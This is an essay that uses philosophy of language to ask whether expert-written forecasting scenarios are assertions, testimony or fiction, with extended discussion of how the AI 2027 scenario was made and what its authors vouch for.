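# Are expert-written forecasting scenarios testimony or fiction?

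## What is a forecasting scenario, and why does it matter whether it is fiction or testimony?

A forecasting scenario is a detailed story of a possible future that its authors present as based on evidence and expertise. It usually starts in the present and covers the following months or years, with dates, figures and invented details such as a company, a minister or a crisis meeting. Military planners, energy companies, climate researchers and, more recently, people who study artificial intelligence have written them. Most include a short note near the top on how to read them, such as "our best guess", "one plausible path" or "a scenario, not a prediction".

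Readers need those lines because the story alone leaves open whether its author was wrong if the events don't happen. A novelist who writes that a city falls to an invading army in 2027 has made no mistake if the city still stands at the end of the year, but a forecaster who put the same sentence in a briefing would be wrong. Now suppose a retired general writes a dated scenario in which the city falls. She has made up the mayor and the dialogue, as a novelist would, but her troop numbers have footnotes, and people are reading her because she knows about armies. It is unclear whether she would be wrong if the city stood.

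The answer can matter a good deal, since people sell shares, back laws and change careers partly because of such stories. If the general was telling her readers what she thinks will happen, they have taken an expert's word for it, and they can ask for her reasons and reproach her if she had none. If she was writing fiction, she wasn't claiming that any of it will happen, so they have no expert's word to rely on. Most actual scenarios fall somewhere between the two, and saying where requires a few distinctions from the philosophy of language.

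### What a speaker does with a sentence

The oldest of these separates the content of a sentence from what a speaker does with it. Someone can tell you that there is beer in the fridge, ask whether there is, wish that there were, or tell you to put some there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry uses these examples to introduce *force*, the term for what the speaker does, such as asserting, asking, guessing, supposing, or inviting someone to imagine. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce observed that a proposition stays the same whether a person affirms, denies, doubts or merely expresses it.

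The grammar of "The city fell in March 2027" doesn't show whether the writer of a scenario means it as a claim. An actor who says on stage "I'm in the biology department" uses the same words a biologist would use, and nobody in the audience concludes that the actor works there. Donald Davidson argued from cases like this that no conventional sign could guarantee that a speaker is asserting something, because jokers, liars and actors would use the sign too. Even a preface can be part of the fiction, as in novels with invented editors.

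Gottlob Frege noticed that someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" asserts the whole sentence without asserting that it is raining. Perhaps much of a scenario works this way. An author who writes that a blockade begins in June and that chip prices triple by August may be asserting only that we should expect those prices if the blockade happens. But scenarios seldom state the "if", so the reader has to supply it.

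*Assertion* is the force that matters most here. To assert something is to present it as true, so that others can hold you to it. A person who guesses also presents something as true in a way, but differs from an asserter in what she owes afterwards. Philosophers call this obligation *commitment*. The speaker must defend the claim if someone challenges it, and withdraw it if someone shows it to be wrong. There are two main accounts of commitment. Peirce thought of it as liability, so that whoever asserts a falsehood is open to social or moral penalties unless she has a sufficient excuse. Robert Brandom and John MacFarlane look instead at how the conversation must go on. If you tell a friend that the last train leaves at 11:40, she may fairly ask how you know. You can say that you read the timetable, or pass the question along by saying that the clerk told you. If you can do neither, you should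 take the claim back.

Commitment also comes in degrees. Saying "I think the last train leaves at 11:40" commits you to less than the plain statement does, and so does adding "probably". Words like these are *hedges*. Promises can't be hedged in the same way. "Maybe I will do it" is a normal thing to say, but "I promise that maybe I will do it" doesn't promise anything.

Statements about the future fit this picture a little awkwardly. Suppose the organisers of a large lottery have drawn the winning ticket and neither of us has heard the result. Timothy Williamson argued that I should not tell you flatly "Your ticket did not win", however unlikely a win was, because I do not know it. Some philosophers dispute this, but if he is even roughly right, forecasters are always in this position, since they have little more than probabilities to go on. That would explain why careful forecasters hedge.

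Turning out wrong is also different from having spoken improperly. Under Williamson's rule that one should assert only what one knows, every unhedged forecast that failed was improper when the forecaster made it. Ordinary speakers seem to be more lenient, though early experiments suggested otherwise. In experiments that Turri published in 2013, participants read about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex among her watches, and most answered that she should not tell a guest she owns one. Kneer (2017) and Reuter and Brössel (2019) asked instead whether such a statement was permissible, and majorities accepted false statements that the speaker had good grounds to believe. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) then found that participants in the earlier studies had read "should" as asking what would serve Maria's aims. When they corrected the wording, most participants gave the lenient answer.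 These vignettes are not about forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence here. Still, they suggest that if the general whose city did not fall had good reasons for her forecast, she did nothing wrong in making it, though she cannot go on saying that she was right.

### Taking someone's word and reading a thermometer

Philosophers use *testimony* to mean a statement on which others may base a belief because the speaker vouches for it. For example, when a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, you have testimony that it is.

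You can learn from people's words without taking their word for anything, much as you learn the temperature from a thermometer. A broken thermometer may annoy you, but you can hardly feel let down by it as you would by a friend, because it hasn't vouched for anything. A man who croaks "I'm perfectly well" gives you excellent reason to think he has a cold. Similarly, if defence planners write a scenario in which an invasion comes by sea, you can infer that they worry about the coast, whether or not they expect an invasion.

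Richard Moran built an account of testimony on this contrast. In *Getting told and being believed* (2005), he argued that believing a speaker is distinct from believing a statement, and that someone who tells you something gives you a reason of an essentially different kind from ordinary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* entry sets out one argument for this. My fingerprint on the counter of the ice cream shop is evidence that I was there, whether or not I meant to leave it, but my assurance that I was there counts in favour of the claim only because I intended it to. A second argument, which the entry's notes credit to Moran and to Benjamin McMyler, is that a hearer who takes a speaker's word can acquire a right to complain if it proves false, whereas mere evidence gives nobody that right.

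The best-known objection comes from Jennifer Lackey, and it is a good one. Your friend tells you that the shop is open, and a stranger named Evelyn overhears. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is as good a judge of what people say. Your friend has assured only you, but it is hard to see how that makes your belief any better founded than Evelyn's. The assurance seems to add nothing to the grounds for believing.

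The objection does less damage to the point about complaint. If the shop turns out to be shut, you can reproach your friend for telling you it was open, but Evelyn, who was only listening in, cannot do so in the same way. So whether a statement is testimony seems to bear more on who must answer for it than on how much a listener can learn from it. The same applies to scenarios, though it is often unclear whom their authors are addressing. An investor who reads a scenario written for military planners is in something like Evelyn's position, since she may learn a lot from it but have nobody to complain to if it turns out to be wrong.

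### Sidney's poet and Sidney's lawyer

Novelists don't have to explain why the events in their books never happened, because everyone understands that a storyteller is not claiming they are real. This convention can be called *fiction's license*. Sir Philip Sidney gave the classic statement of it in *The Defence of Poesy*, which he wrote around 1580, in part to answer the charge that poetry is the mother of lies. He replied that the poet "nothing affirms, and therefore never lies", in the modern spelling of the Poetry Foundation's *Essay on Poetic Theory* series. For Sidney, to lie is to affirm as true something that is false, so astronomers, physicians and above all historians, who affirm many things, can hardly avoid some falsehood. He adds that even a child who sees "Thebes" painted on a door at the theatre does not believe that the door leads to Thebes.

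Whether this is true of all fiction is disputed, since novels do seem to contain claims about the real world. It is still a useful test, because Sidney says how to recognise a poet. The poet cites no authorities and does not labour "to tell you what is or is not", only what should or should not be. By this test, most expert scenarios are not poetry. The experts who write them constantly cite authorities, and many try hard to tell you what will happen.

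Sidney's second example may be closer to the scenario writer than the poet or the historian is. A lawyer argues a point with a made-up case about John of the Stile and John of the Nokes, and nobody thinks he is lying, though neither man exists. Sidney uses this to excuse poets who name their characters. But unlike the poet, the lawyer is still arguing about the actual law, a difference Sidney does not pursue. If the lawyer says that John of the Stile would win, a colleague can object that he would lose. The invented names remove only the claim that the two men exist. When scenario writers make up a company or a president, then, they may be asking readers to treat the whole story as fiction, or they may, like the lawyer, be inventing particulars while still making claims about the real world.

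### Where the genre came from

The modern scenario began as something closer to a lawyer's hypothetical than to a play. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, the research institute that advised the US Air Force, began writing out sequences of events by which a nuclear war might start and unfold. He took the word "scenario" from the film business. He wanted planners to think through decisions they preferred to avoid. *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with Anthony Wiener, describes scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events, constructed to draw attention to causes and decision points. In the terms above, Kahn's scenarios were suppositions, not claims that the war would come.

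General Sir John Hackett brought the form much closer to the novel. Hackett, a former commander of NATO's Northern Army Group, wrote *The Third World War* (1978) with other senior officers and advisers. It describes a Soviet attack on West Germany in August 1985 as a historian might look back on it, and in it nuclear weapons destroy Birmingham and then Minsk. The war never happened, but it would be silly to ask Hackett to retract the destruction of Birmingham, which was part of a fictional story. Readers could still reasonably challenge the lesson he meant them to take from the book, that NATO's conventional forces were too weak.

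Later scenario writers have drawn on both habits, Kahn's of spelling out hypothetical chains of events and Hackett's of telling them as one continuous story. The recent cases differ a good deal in how they describe themselves:

- *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, follows an invented company called OpenBrain towards superhuman AI, and its authors call it their "best guess".
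- *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, whose contents run to the same month, has the opposite label: its authors describe the scenarios as plausible but "not predictive".
- The Citrini memo of February 2026, from the investment-research firm Citrini Research, describes an economic crisis that AI brings on, and told its readers that it was a scenario and not a prediction.
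- *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) has its label in the title, and the word "plan" leaves it open whether its authors foretell the events or recommend them.
- The climate scenarios known as the Shared Socio-economic Pathways, which climate researchers developed in the 2010s and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses, combine written accounts of how the world might develop with modelled figures, and their makers attach no probabilities to them.

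Calling a scenario "plausible" may not tell readers why it was selected. The Centre for Future Generations, for instance, built its set by combining answers to nine yes-or-no questions about AI and discarding combinations that its staff judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They also left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They didn't consider these futures unlikely, but thought the ones with misuse were more useful to policymakers. Readers would therefore be wrong to treat the published set as a survey of what is likely.

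A reader of any of these documents needs to know three things. The first is what the authors vouch for, which could be the events, the dates, the causal links between them, or only the lesson. The second is how the hedges and disclaimers change what the authors must defend or take back. The third is how far someone who cannot check the reasoning should defer to the authors, that is, adopt their view because they are better placed to judge.

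## Can a writer of fiction assert anything about the real world?

If Sidney was right that a poet affirms nothing, then experts who write a scenario that counts as fiction vouch for nothing inside the story, however many footnotes they add. Philosophers mostly agree with Sidney about the easy cases. Neri Marsili (2024), in *Fictions that don't tell the truth*, gives the example of Jorge Luis Borges, who opened a story with a narrator who says he has been a proconsul and a slave in Babylon. Borges had been neither, and nobody calls him a liar. Philosophers disagree about why he wasn't lying, and about whether a novelist who includes a plain historical fact is doing anything more than telling the story.

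### Pretending to assert and inviting readers to imagine

Most philosophers who write on fiction identify it by what authors do with their sentences, or by what they want readers to do, rather than by whether the sentences are true. A physics textbook with mistakes in it is not a novel, and a historical novelist who makes up a conversation has still written fiction even if the conversation turns out to have taken place. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) entry.

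John Searle argued in 1975 that a novelist only pretends to assert. He rejected the idea that storytelling is a speech act of its own, because the sentences in a novel would then have to mean something different from the same sentences in a newspaper, and they don't seem to. A novelist who pretends can keep the ordinary meanings and go through the motions of asserting, as an actor does on stage, without trying to fool anyone. But people often pretend to assert without producing a work of fiction, as when someone does an impression of a politician or says "Lovely weather" in a downpour. Searle also granted that some sentences in novels seem to be serious assertions, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where Tolstoy generalises about happy and unhappy families. So at most he explained what makes a passage fictional, not what makes a book a novel.

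In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), Kendall Walton compares novels to props in children's games. If children playing in a wood agree that the tree stumps are bears, anyone in the game who comes across a stump has to imagine a bear. Similarly, a novel's function is to have readers imagine that things are as the text describes. This fits the fact that people can enjoy a story without wondering what its author intended, but it makes the category of fiction far too broad. W. H. Prescott's *History of the Conquest of Peru* is so vivid that readers can hardly help picturing the events, and Walton accepted that if the book prescribes that reaction, it is fiction in his sense. He didn't mind, because he wanted to replace the everyday notion of fiction. But this is a problem for anyone who wants to know what an author has claimed, because Prescott was certainly telling his readers what happened in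 Peru. A writer can ask people to imagine something and also tell them that it is true, so a scenario writer who invites her readers to picture 2030 may also be telling them what she expects.

Gregory Currie's account, in *The Nature of Fiction* (1990), would exclude Prescott from fiction. Currie held that an author of fiction intends readers to make believe what the text says, and to do so because they recognise that intention. He added that a work of fiction, if it is true at all, must be true only by accident. A writer who sets down real events from memory has therefore written non-fiction, even if she has repressed the memory and thinks she is inventing. But this condition also excludes ordinary novels. Stacie Friend, in *Fiction as a Genre*, points out that Elizabeth Gaskell opened *Mary Barton* by describing real fields near Manchester and the public footpath through them, and meant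 the description to be true. Currie answered that most novels are a patchwork of fiction and assertion. Friend objects that this explains very little about how the pieces add up to a novel.

Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen (1994) came closest to describing fiction's license in terms of commitment. On their account, an author of fiction wants readers to make believe that her sentences carry the usual commitments, while knowing that they don't. Readers imagine, for example, that somebody would have to defend "The city fell", but know that nobody does. They therefore cannot infer from a sentence in a novel that the author believes it or that it is true. Yet readers of historical novels constantly draw such inferences, and often seem right to do so. People who read Patrick O'Brian's sea stories learn a good deal about Nelson's navy, and the books would be worse if they didn't.

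### Two dolphins in Hawaii

In Karen Joy Fowler's novel *We Are All Completely Beside Ourselves*, the narrator mentions that activists released two dolphins from the University of Hawaii in 1977, and that the men responsible faced charges of grand theft. Fowler had researched the case, and these details are correct. A reader who has never heard of it will probably believe them. Has Fowler told this reader that the release happened?

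In *Fictions that Purport to Tell the Truth*, Marsili (2023) describes two views. According to the *Assertion View*, authors can use explicit statements in a work of fiction to make assertions about the real world, while according to the *Nonassertion View* they never can.

In 2019, James Edwin Mahon defended a strict version of the Nonassertion View, holding that appearing in a novel is enough to stop a statement from being an assertion. Daisy Dixon's reply, *Novel Assertions* (2022), begins by identifying three marks of assertion in his argument. Critics can fault an assertion for being false. In a written text, the author of an assertion affirms that the people and events described existed before the text did. And the author must say it outright, not merely suggest it. When George Eliot writes that a linen-weaver called Silas Marner worked in a cottage near Raveloe, she isn't affirming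 that he existed, and it would be silly to correct her. Mahon extended this to Daniel Defoe, whose preface presented *Robinson Crusoe* as a history of fact. Mahon thinks Defoe only pretended to affirm this, because readers of the time doubted that romances could convey serious truths and he wanted them to take the book's moral truths seriously.

Dixon accepted the three marks for the sake of argument and found sentences in novels that seem to have all of them. Some are general reflections, as when Eliot remarks in *Middlemarch* that people who can see a question from only one side have narrow minds. Others describe the historical background. Heather Morris based *The Tattooist of Auschwitz* (2018) on a survivor's memories and published it as a novel. The Auschwitz Memorial Research Center still criticised it for errors about gassing methods, the use of penicillin and the stations on the main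 character's railway journey, so its researchers evidently did not think that calling the book a novel excused them.

Marsili replies that each of Dixon's criteria for assertion is too weak. People can fault a speaker for a false hint as well as for a false statement, so being open to criticism doesn't show that a speaker has asserted anything. Someone who asserts a claim also guarantees it, and must back it up or take it back. A historian presents her sentences directly as true, whereas the reader of a novel must first take a sentence as part of the story and then guess, from context and genre, that the author also means it about the real world. A sentence can also be explicit without being a direct claim about the real world.

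The appeal to guarantees comes close to assuming what it should prove. Marsili says that a fiction writer, by definition, does not guarantee any particular sentence in the work, which is what Dixon denies. Friend makes the same complaint about Gaskell's fields, saying that refusing to call the sentence an assertion because it occurs in a novel begs the question. The point about guessing is better, because a reader of a historical novel has to work out which sentences to believe, which a reader of a biography ordinarily doesn't have to do.

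### Misleading without lying

Marsili defends a moderate version of the Nonassertion View. He thinks writers of fiction cannot assert, but can indirectly communicate that something in the story is also true. In a 2024 paper, he concludes that they can therefore mislead their readers but cannot lie to them.

Most philosophers agree that a liar says something she believes to be false. Borges did that too, so they need a further condition to separate lying from fiction. Some require that the speaker intends to deceive, others that she asserts the falsehood. Novels are a problem for the first condition. The narrator of Chuck Palahniuk's *Fight Club* says that he met Tyler at a nudist beach, but he and Tyler turn out to be the same person. Palahniuk deceived his readers on purpose, yet they don't call him a liar. Lance Armstrong's readers did call him one when it came out that he had used illegal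 substances throughout the career he described in his autobiography. Requiring a liar to deceive people about the real world, and not just about a story, might explain the difference, but it would exclude some lies. If a friend asks you how *Moby-Dick* ends and you say that Ahab kills the whale, you have lied to her about a story.

A harder case is the novelist who sets out to deceive readers about history. In *Les Misérables*, Victor Hugo interrupts the story with a long account of the battle of Waterloo, in which he mentions that Napoleon was an artillery officer. Marsili imagines that Hugo had instead written that Napoleon never trained in artillery, knowing this was false and hoping readers would blame the defeat on his lack of training. Intuitions conflict about whether this would be a lie, so Marsili asks whether Hugo could later say, without contradicting himself, that he never meant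 to suggest it was true. Someone who had made the claim in a serious conversation about French history could not, but someone who had said only "My history professor told me that Napoleon never trained in artillery" could, by explaining that he was showing how bad the professor was.

Marsili thinks that Hugo could say it too. He might tell an interviewer that he added the detail for colour, and that Napoleon was in fact a very competent artilleryman. Gore Vidal really did give what amounted to the same answer when the historian Richard Current criticised a minor inaccuracy in his novel *Lincoln*. Marsili infers that Hugo would have misled his readers without lying to them, but he doesn't think this clears Hugo of blame. The interviewer may have good reason not to believe Hugo, and can blame him for the trick. If anything, authors are better placed than historians to spread a falsehood without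 having to answer for it, because they can always say that they were only telling a story.

Marsili concedes that his denial test gives evidence, not proof. The test also seems to support a slightly different conclusion from the one he needs. That Hugo could deny making a claim about Napoleon suggests that he didn't make one *directly*. He could still have asserted something indirectly, unless all assertions are direct.

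Manuel García-Carpintero argues in *Assertions in Fictions* that Fowler does two things with one sentence. She invites readers to imagine, as part of the story, that activists freed the dolphins, and in doing so she also asserts that they did. Readers can infer the assertion from the invitation. By asking them to imagine this, Fowler commits herself to its being worth their while. Her novel has serious ambitions and animal rights is one of its themes, so imagining this would hardly be worthwhile if the facts that frame the moral question were false. She must therefore be committing herself to those facts as well. Oddly, what she asserts indirectly is exactly what her sentence says. But the account explains why the kind of book matters, since a fairy tale gives readers no reason to make the same inference. It also means that readers can properly criticise Fowler if the dolphin story is false,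 or if it is true only by luck. Voltolini (2021) holds a similar view, that we learn facts of this kind from what literary authors imply, and not from literature as such.

Mitchell Green argues that speakers can't assert something by implying it. Suppose you ask a colleague to dinner and she replies "I have to study", though she knows that studying wouldn't prevent her from coming. She has misled you but hasn't lied. Green reasons that anyone who asserts what she believes to be false is lying, so your colleague can't have asserted that she couldn't come. García-Carpintero answers that only someone who explicitly asserts a falsehood lies, and that someone who asserts one indirectly merely misleads. His answer fits how people use the word "lie", but it stretches the word "assert" to cover many hints.

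With that answer, García-Carpintero agrees with Marsili about nearly everything an ordinary reader would notice. Both think that novelists can convey facts through their stories, and that a novelist who deliberately conveys a falsehood misleads without lying. They still disagree about whether Fowler has vouched for the claim about the dolphins, and so has to defend or withdraw it, or has only led readers to believe it.

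### Three tests and a sentence from *Wolf Hall*

The dispute raises three questions about any sentence in a story. If the author believed the sentence was false, could a reader fairly accuse her of lying (the *lying test*)? Is "How do you know?" a fair challenge to her (the *challenge test*)? If someone shows that the sentence is false, must she take it back (the *retraction test*)?

Dixon quotes a sentence from *Wolf Hall* (2009), Hilary Mantel's novel about England in the years before Henry VIII broke with Rome: "In the year 1516 a daughter was born, the Princess Mary, small but vigorous." The real Mary was born in 1516.

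For the lying test, suppose that Mantel had known the right year and still written 1518. If she had done it to bring two scenes closer together, it would be absurd to call her a liar. If she had done it to plant a false belief about the Tudors, Dixon would say that she had lied in the background of her story, while Marsili and García-Carpintero would say that she had misled people. Newspaper usage partly supports Dixon. The columnist Simon Jenkins has accused the makers of historical films and series of deliberately telling lies, and Masha Gessen wrote that the HBO series *Chernobyl* had crossed from fiction into lying. Both may have been using the word loosely, as people do when they call an honest mistake a lie. Still, Mantel could have said "I moved the birth for the sake of the plot" without contradicting herself, and a biographer of Mary could not. So the answer to the lying test is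 probably no, but García-Carpintero's indirect asserters get the same answer, so an author whom nobody could call a liar may still have vouched for something.

The challenge test gives different results for the two parts of the sentence. A reader could reasonably have asked Mantel "How do you know it was 1516?", and she could have replied by naming a history book. The reader could also reasonably have asked "How do you know that she was vigorous?", but here "I made that up" would be a complete answer, and few readers would think less of her for it. The same answer about the year would disappoint readers, because they would have assumed that she had looked it up.

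Whether the challenge seems fair also depends on what kind of book people think they are reading. Friend shows this with a passage from Simon Winchester's *The Surgeon of Crowthorne* (1998) that describes, from the inside, the thoughts of an Irish soldier deserting from the Union army in 1864. The book is non-fiction, and readers who learn this immediately wonder how Winchester knows what the man was thinking. They would not ask if they took it for a novel, because novelists describe characters' thoughts all the time.

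For the retraction test, suppose historians discovered that Mary was born in 1515. A biographer would have to correct her next edition, but Mantel would not have had to change a word, because it would still be true in the novel that the princess was born in 1516. If Mantel had meant her readers to learn the date, she ought to have stopped telling them it was right, which is a retraction of a sort. But she could also have said that she never offered it as history, which would be denying that she had made a claim rather than retracting one. If she invented "small but vigorous", she would have had nothing to retract.

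This suggests that she vouched for the year to some extent, though less firmly than a biographer would have, and that she need not have vouched for the rest of the sentence in the same way. García-Carpintero's description seems to fit the year slightly better than Marsili's does, because if she had vouched for nothing, it is hard to see why she should have had to say where she got the date. A supporter of Marsili could answer that we can fairly ask people to account for their hints too, and it isn't obvious how to settle that.

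### Why the word "fiction" doesn't settle it

A fairy tale and *Wolf Hall* are both fiction, but if a fairy tale began "In the year 1516 a daughter was born", its author would not be making a claim about the real world under any of the tests. The word "fiction" on a cover therefore can't determine whether a writer is making one.

Friend's explanation is that fiction and non-fiction are very broad genres, and that a book's genre guides how people read and judge it. James Frey presented *A Million Little Pieces* as the true story of his own drug abuse. Readers were outraged to learn that he had fabricated much of it, and Friend remarks that nobody would have minded if it had been published as a novel. Some features are *standard* for a genre and tend to place a book in it, as made-up people and events do for fiction. Others are *contra-standard* and tend to keep a book out, as made-up people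 do for non-fiction. But such features seldom decide a book's genre alone. Tacitus invented speeches and battle scenes, but his *Annals* are still history, because he meant to write history and Roman readers knew that historians wrote this way. Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire* is a novel, although it consists of a poem with a long commentary, which is how scholars publish poems. A book's genre also depends on which genre the author meant it for and on the conventions of the time.

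Readers expect different things of different genres of fiction, and they expect realistic and historical novels to be accurate about their settings. Friend says that if *The Surgeon of Crowthorne* were a novel, we wouldn't mind if Winchester had invented the deserter, but we might mind if no Irishmen had served in the Union army. She thinks people who excuse a falsehood because it is "only fiction" haven't paid enough attention to what readers expect. Dixon similarly holds that a historical novelist may take liberties, but if she departs far enough from the established history, she has written fantasy or magical realism.

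Friend's account relies on the author's intention to write fiction or non-fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this seems circular if that intention is part of what makes a book fiction. The problem may not matter much for deciding what a particular author owes her readers, as long as they can tell what she meant them to expect.

The circle is more awkward for forecasting scenarios, because their authors often intend to write a scenario rather than a novel or a report. Scenarios have invented companies and crisis meetings, as novels do, and sources and estimates, as reports do. Friend allows that a whole work can be both fiction and non-fiction, as Shakespeare's history plays perhaps are. Marsili's argument does not settle whether scenario writers assert anything, because he claims only that authors cannot assert anything in works that count as fiction. He takes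 no stand on borderline works, though he suggests that the clearer it is that a sentence belongs to a work of fiction, the clearer it is that its author isn't asserting it. García-Carpintero describes a thinly disguised account of real people that its author has published as a novel to get past a censor or avoid a lawsuit. It is too dull to be worth reading as a story but full of reliable information. He says the author only pretends to be making fiction, and the assertions are real.

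Friend thinks an author's own word about what she is writing counts for more when the practice is still young. *In Cold Blood* counts as non-fiction largely because Truman Capote said it was a new kind of journalism, at a time when journalists did not write like novelists. Readers of scenarios likewise have few settled conventions to go by, so they must rely heavily on the few lines in which the authors say how to take the story. But an author's word doesn't settle the question. Capote also needed the *New Yorker* to publish him as a journalist and other writers to take up his methods. Frey meant his book to pass as non-fiction, and his publisher reclassified it once the truth was out.

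## Is a story offered as a "best guess" a prediction its authors must answer for?

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors present *AI 2027* as a prediction, which Hilary Mantel could hardly have done with *Wolf Hall*. In the introduction they call the story their "best guess" at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. They say that it isn't a recommendation and that their goal is "predictive accuracy". They are risking concrete predictions, they explain, so that people can judge years later who was right.

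The authors are more cautious elsewhere. They say they are depicting one of many possible futures, and that predicting how superhuman AI would go in 2027 is as impossible as predicting how a third world war would go. Calling the story a "guess" also seems to commit them to less than calling it a "prediction" would. If the story turns out badly wrong, they might seem entitled to say they were only guessing.

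### How the authors made it

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues put a lot of work into this guess. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative when the scenario came out. The group wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and began again.

Kokotajlo described the writing process to the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. When the team reached the strangest parts of 2027, they would stop writing, run war games, and take ideas from what the players did. They ran about 25 in all. In one, somebody suggested having advanced AI systems build reliable lie detectors that two governments could use to check that each was keeping to a treaty. Kokotajlo said the team hadn't been thinking about this. More than 100 people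 commented on the draft, and the team published research supplements on questions such as what goals future AI systems might have.

The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The authors joke in the introduction that the fun parts are his and the boring parts are theirs. Lifland told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging." Roose's article also ran in Malaysia's The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). On their account, then, Alexander changed the story's style but not its events.

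Some people had dismissed Kokotajlo's scenario forecast as science fiction, so Sun asked him how such a forecast differs from speculative fiction. He answered that most fiction writers want to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would actually happen. He saw the difference at a workshop where the think tank AI Impacts asked people to write short stories about the future. Some participants, like him, wrote timelines that began in the present and gave dates. Others invented a character and described, say, a day in her life in 2035 with her AI husband. He thinks it is dangerous to learn from most fiction because its authors aren't trying to represent reality correctly.

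This answer depends on what a writer is trying to do, so it would hold even if Kokotajlo's guesses were poor. But it fits the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, in which humans lose control of AI, better than the "slowdown" ending. The authors wrote the race ending by following what seemed most plausible to them. They added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome as well, and asked what would most likely lead to one from the same starting point.

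### Predicting without knowing

If you predict who will win a close election, it would be odd for someone to reply "How do you know?", because you obviously don't, but they could fairly ask "Why do you think that?" This is one reason why *Iffy predictions and proper expectations* (Benton and Turri, 2014) treats predicting as an act of its own, weaker than asserting and stronger than guessing. It proposes that you may predict something if and only if you properly expect it, which means that your evidence makes it more likely than not. On this view, forecasters need good grounds but not knowledge. A lottery ticket holder can predict that her ticket will lose, even though on Williamson's view she cannot assert it.

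A prediction doesn't have to be in the future tense. If you ask a fan about next week's playoff and she says "Boston wins the series in five games", she has made a prediction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues tell their story in the present tense, as many novelists do, but Benton and Turri would not conclude from the tense that the story contains no predictions.

The scenario's "best guess" is a prediction in Benton and Turri's terms. On their account, a guess needs no evidence and earns no credit if it comes true. "I have no idea, but I'm going to guess that Boston won" sounds fine, but it sounds slightly wrong with "predict" in place of "guess". The scenario's writers evidently do have some idea, because they cite extrapolated trends, exercises and experience at OpenAI in support of the scenario. They use "best guess" as a doctor might use it for a diagnosis she has reached on the available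 evidence.

It makes a difference whether a forecaster uses the word "predict". "I predict that she will win but I don't know that she will" makes sense, but "She will win but I don't know that she will" sounds self-defeating. Cariani, in *On Predicting*, infers that saying "She will win" is both an assertion and a prediction, while saying "I predict that she will win" is only a prediction. Nearly all the sentences in the body of *AI 2027* leave out "we predict". Taken alone, they would commit the authors to knowing what will happen. Presumably the introduction has the same effect as putting "we predict" in front of each sentence, but someone who reads one of them in a quotation doesn't see the introduction. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that people sometimes think the authors are more confident than they are.

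The requirement that a predicted event be more likely than not is also too strict for much of a scenario. Benton and Turri discuss fans who "predict" the winner of a basketball tournament with more than 64 teams, though no team has an even chance. They aren't sure whether these fans are predicting or guessing. Cariani thinks you can properly predict that Spain will win the World Cup if you have good reason to think Spain more likely to win than any other team, even if you wouldn't bet on Spain against all the others together.

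Some events in the scenario, such as Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, are predictions only in this relaxed sense. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the team had asked people in Washington what they expected, that nobody knew, and that the team "picked the best guess and ran with that". He added that people shouldn't read too much into it.

In the podcast *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), Kokotajlo called the story as a whole the future that seemed most likely to the team, though he expected them to be wrong in a bunch of ways. If he meant this literally, he probably had no good grounds for it, because it is hard to see how anyone could compare the story with every other story of the same length and detail. He conceded to Sun that the chance of exactly these events is extremely small, and said he expected a lot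 of broad similarities between the story and what happens. The claim of broad similarities is much weaker, and trends and exercises could support it.

The slowdown ending needs different treatment because the two endings cannot both come true. Cariani allows conditional predictions, such as "If Liz runs, she will win." We may never learn whether that prediction was right, since Liz may not run. The authors can be read as predicting in the slowdown ending what would follow if an AI company in this position chose to slow down. If no company ever faces that choice, we won't learn whether they were right.

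### Putting a theory up for debate

Another reading is that the authors put their scenario forward for people to argue about, without believing it. They encourage readers to debate and counter it, offered prizes for alternatives, and say they aren't particularly attached to this version. Lifland said on the podcast that he hoped others would point to the part they disagreed with and explain why.

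Researchers often assert what is only their best guess. Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford, and his co-authors wrote that genetics and archaeology reveal a dual origin of domestic dogs. When a journalist asked how confident he was that people had domesticated dogs twice, Larson said that if he was being bold it was "a 7 out of 10". Fleisher's *Endorsement and Assertion* argues that Larson did nothing wrong, because a field needs people who will defend a theory before the evidence is in, and colleagues who hear it know they are supposed to argue back. Fleisher calls the attitude behind such claims *endorsement*, a commitment to defending a theory without necessarily believing it.

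Fleisher places a restriction on endorsement. Imagine that Gerry, a biologist, argues that if a certain DNA test gives a certain result, then dogs were domesticated twice, and that she ran the test and got that result. She can put forward her conclusion, and the disputed link between the result and the conclusion, for the sake of debate. But she needs to be right that she ran the test and got the result, because her colleagues will rely on her for that. If Fleisher is right, *AI 2027* would be answerable in the ordinary way for the number of exercises it reports and for what it says about existing AI systems, even if it had offered the whole story of 2027 only to start an argument.

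Larson's case is compatible with the view that the authors made a prediction. Seven out of ten is better than even, so Larson meets Benton and Turri's standard for predicting, and one can predict something in order to start an argument about it. The case of Ellie, an imaginary researcher in Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement*, conflicts with that view more clearly. She defends a theory and tells people it is right, though she doesn't believe it or even think it the best theory available. If Kokotajlo were like Ellie, nobody could reproach him for expecting the wrong future, since he wouldn't have expected it. But he says he did expect something like it. He also told Sun that the team hadn't written the story with any particular lesson in mind, which would be odd if he were an advocate.

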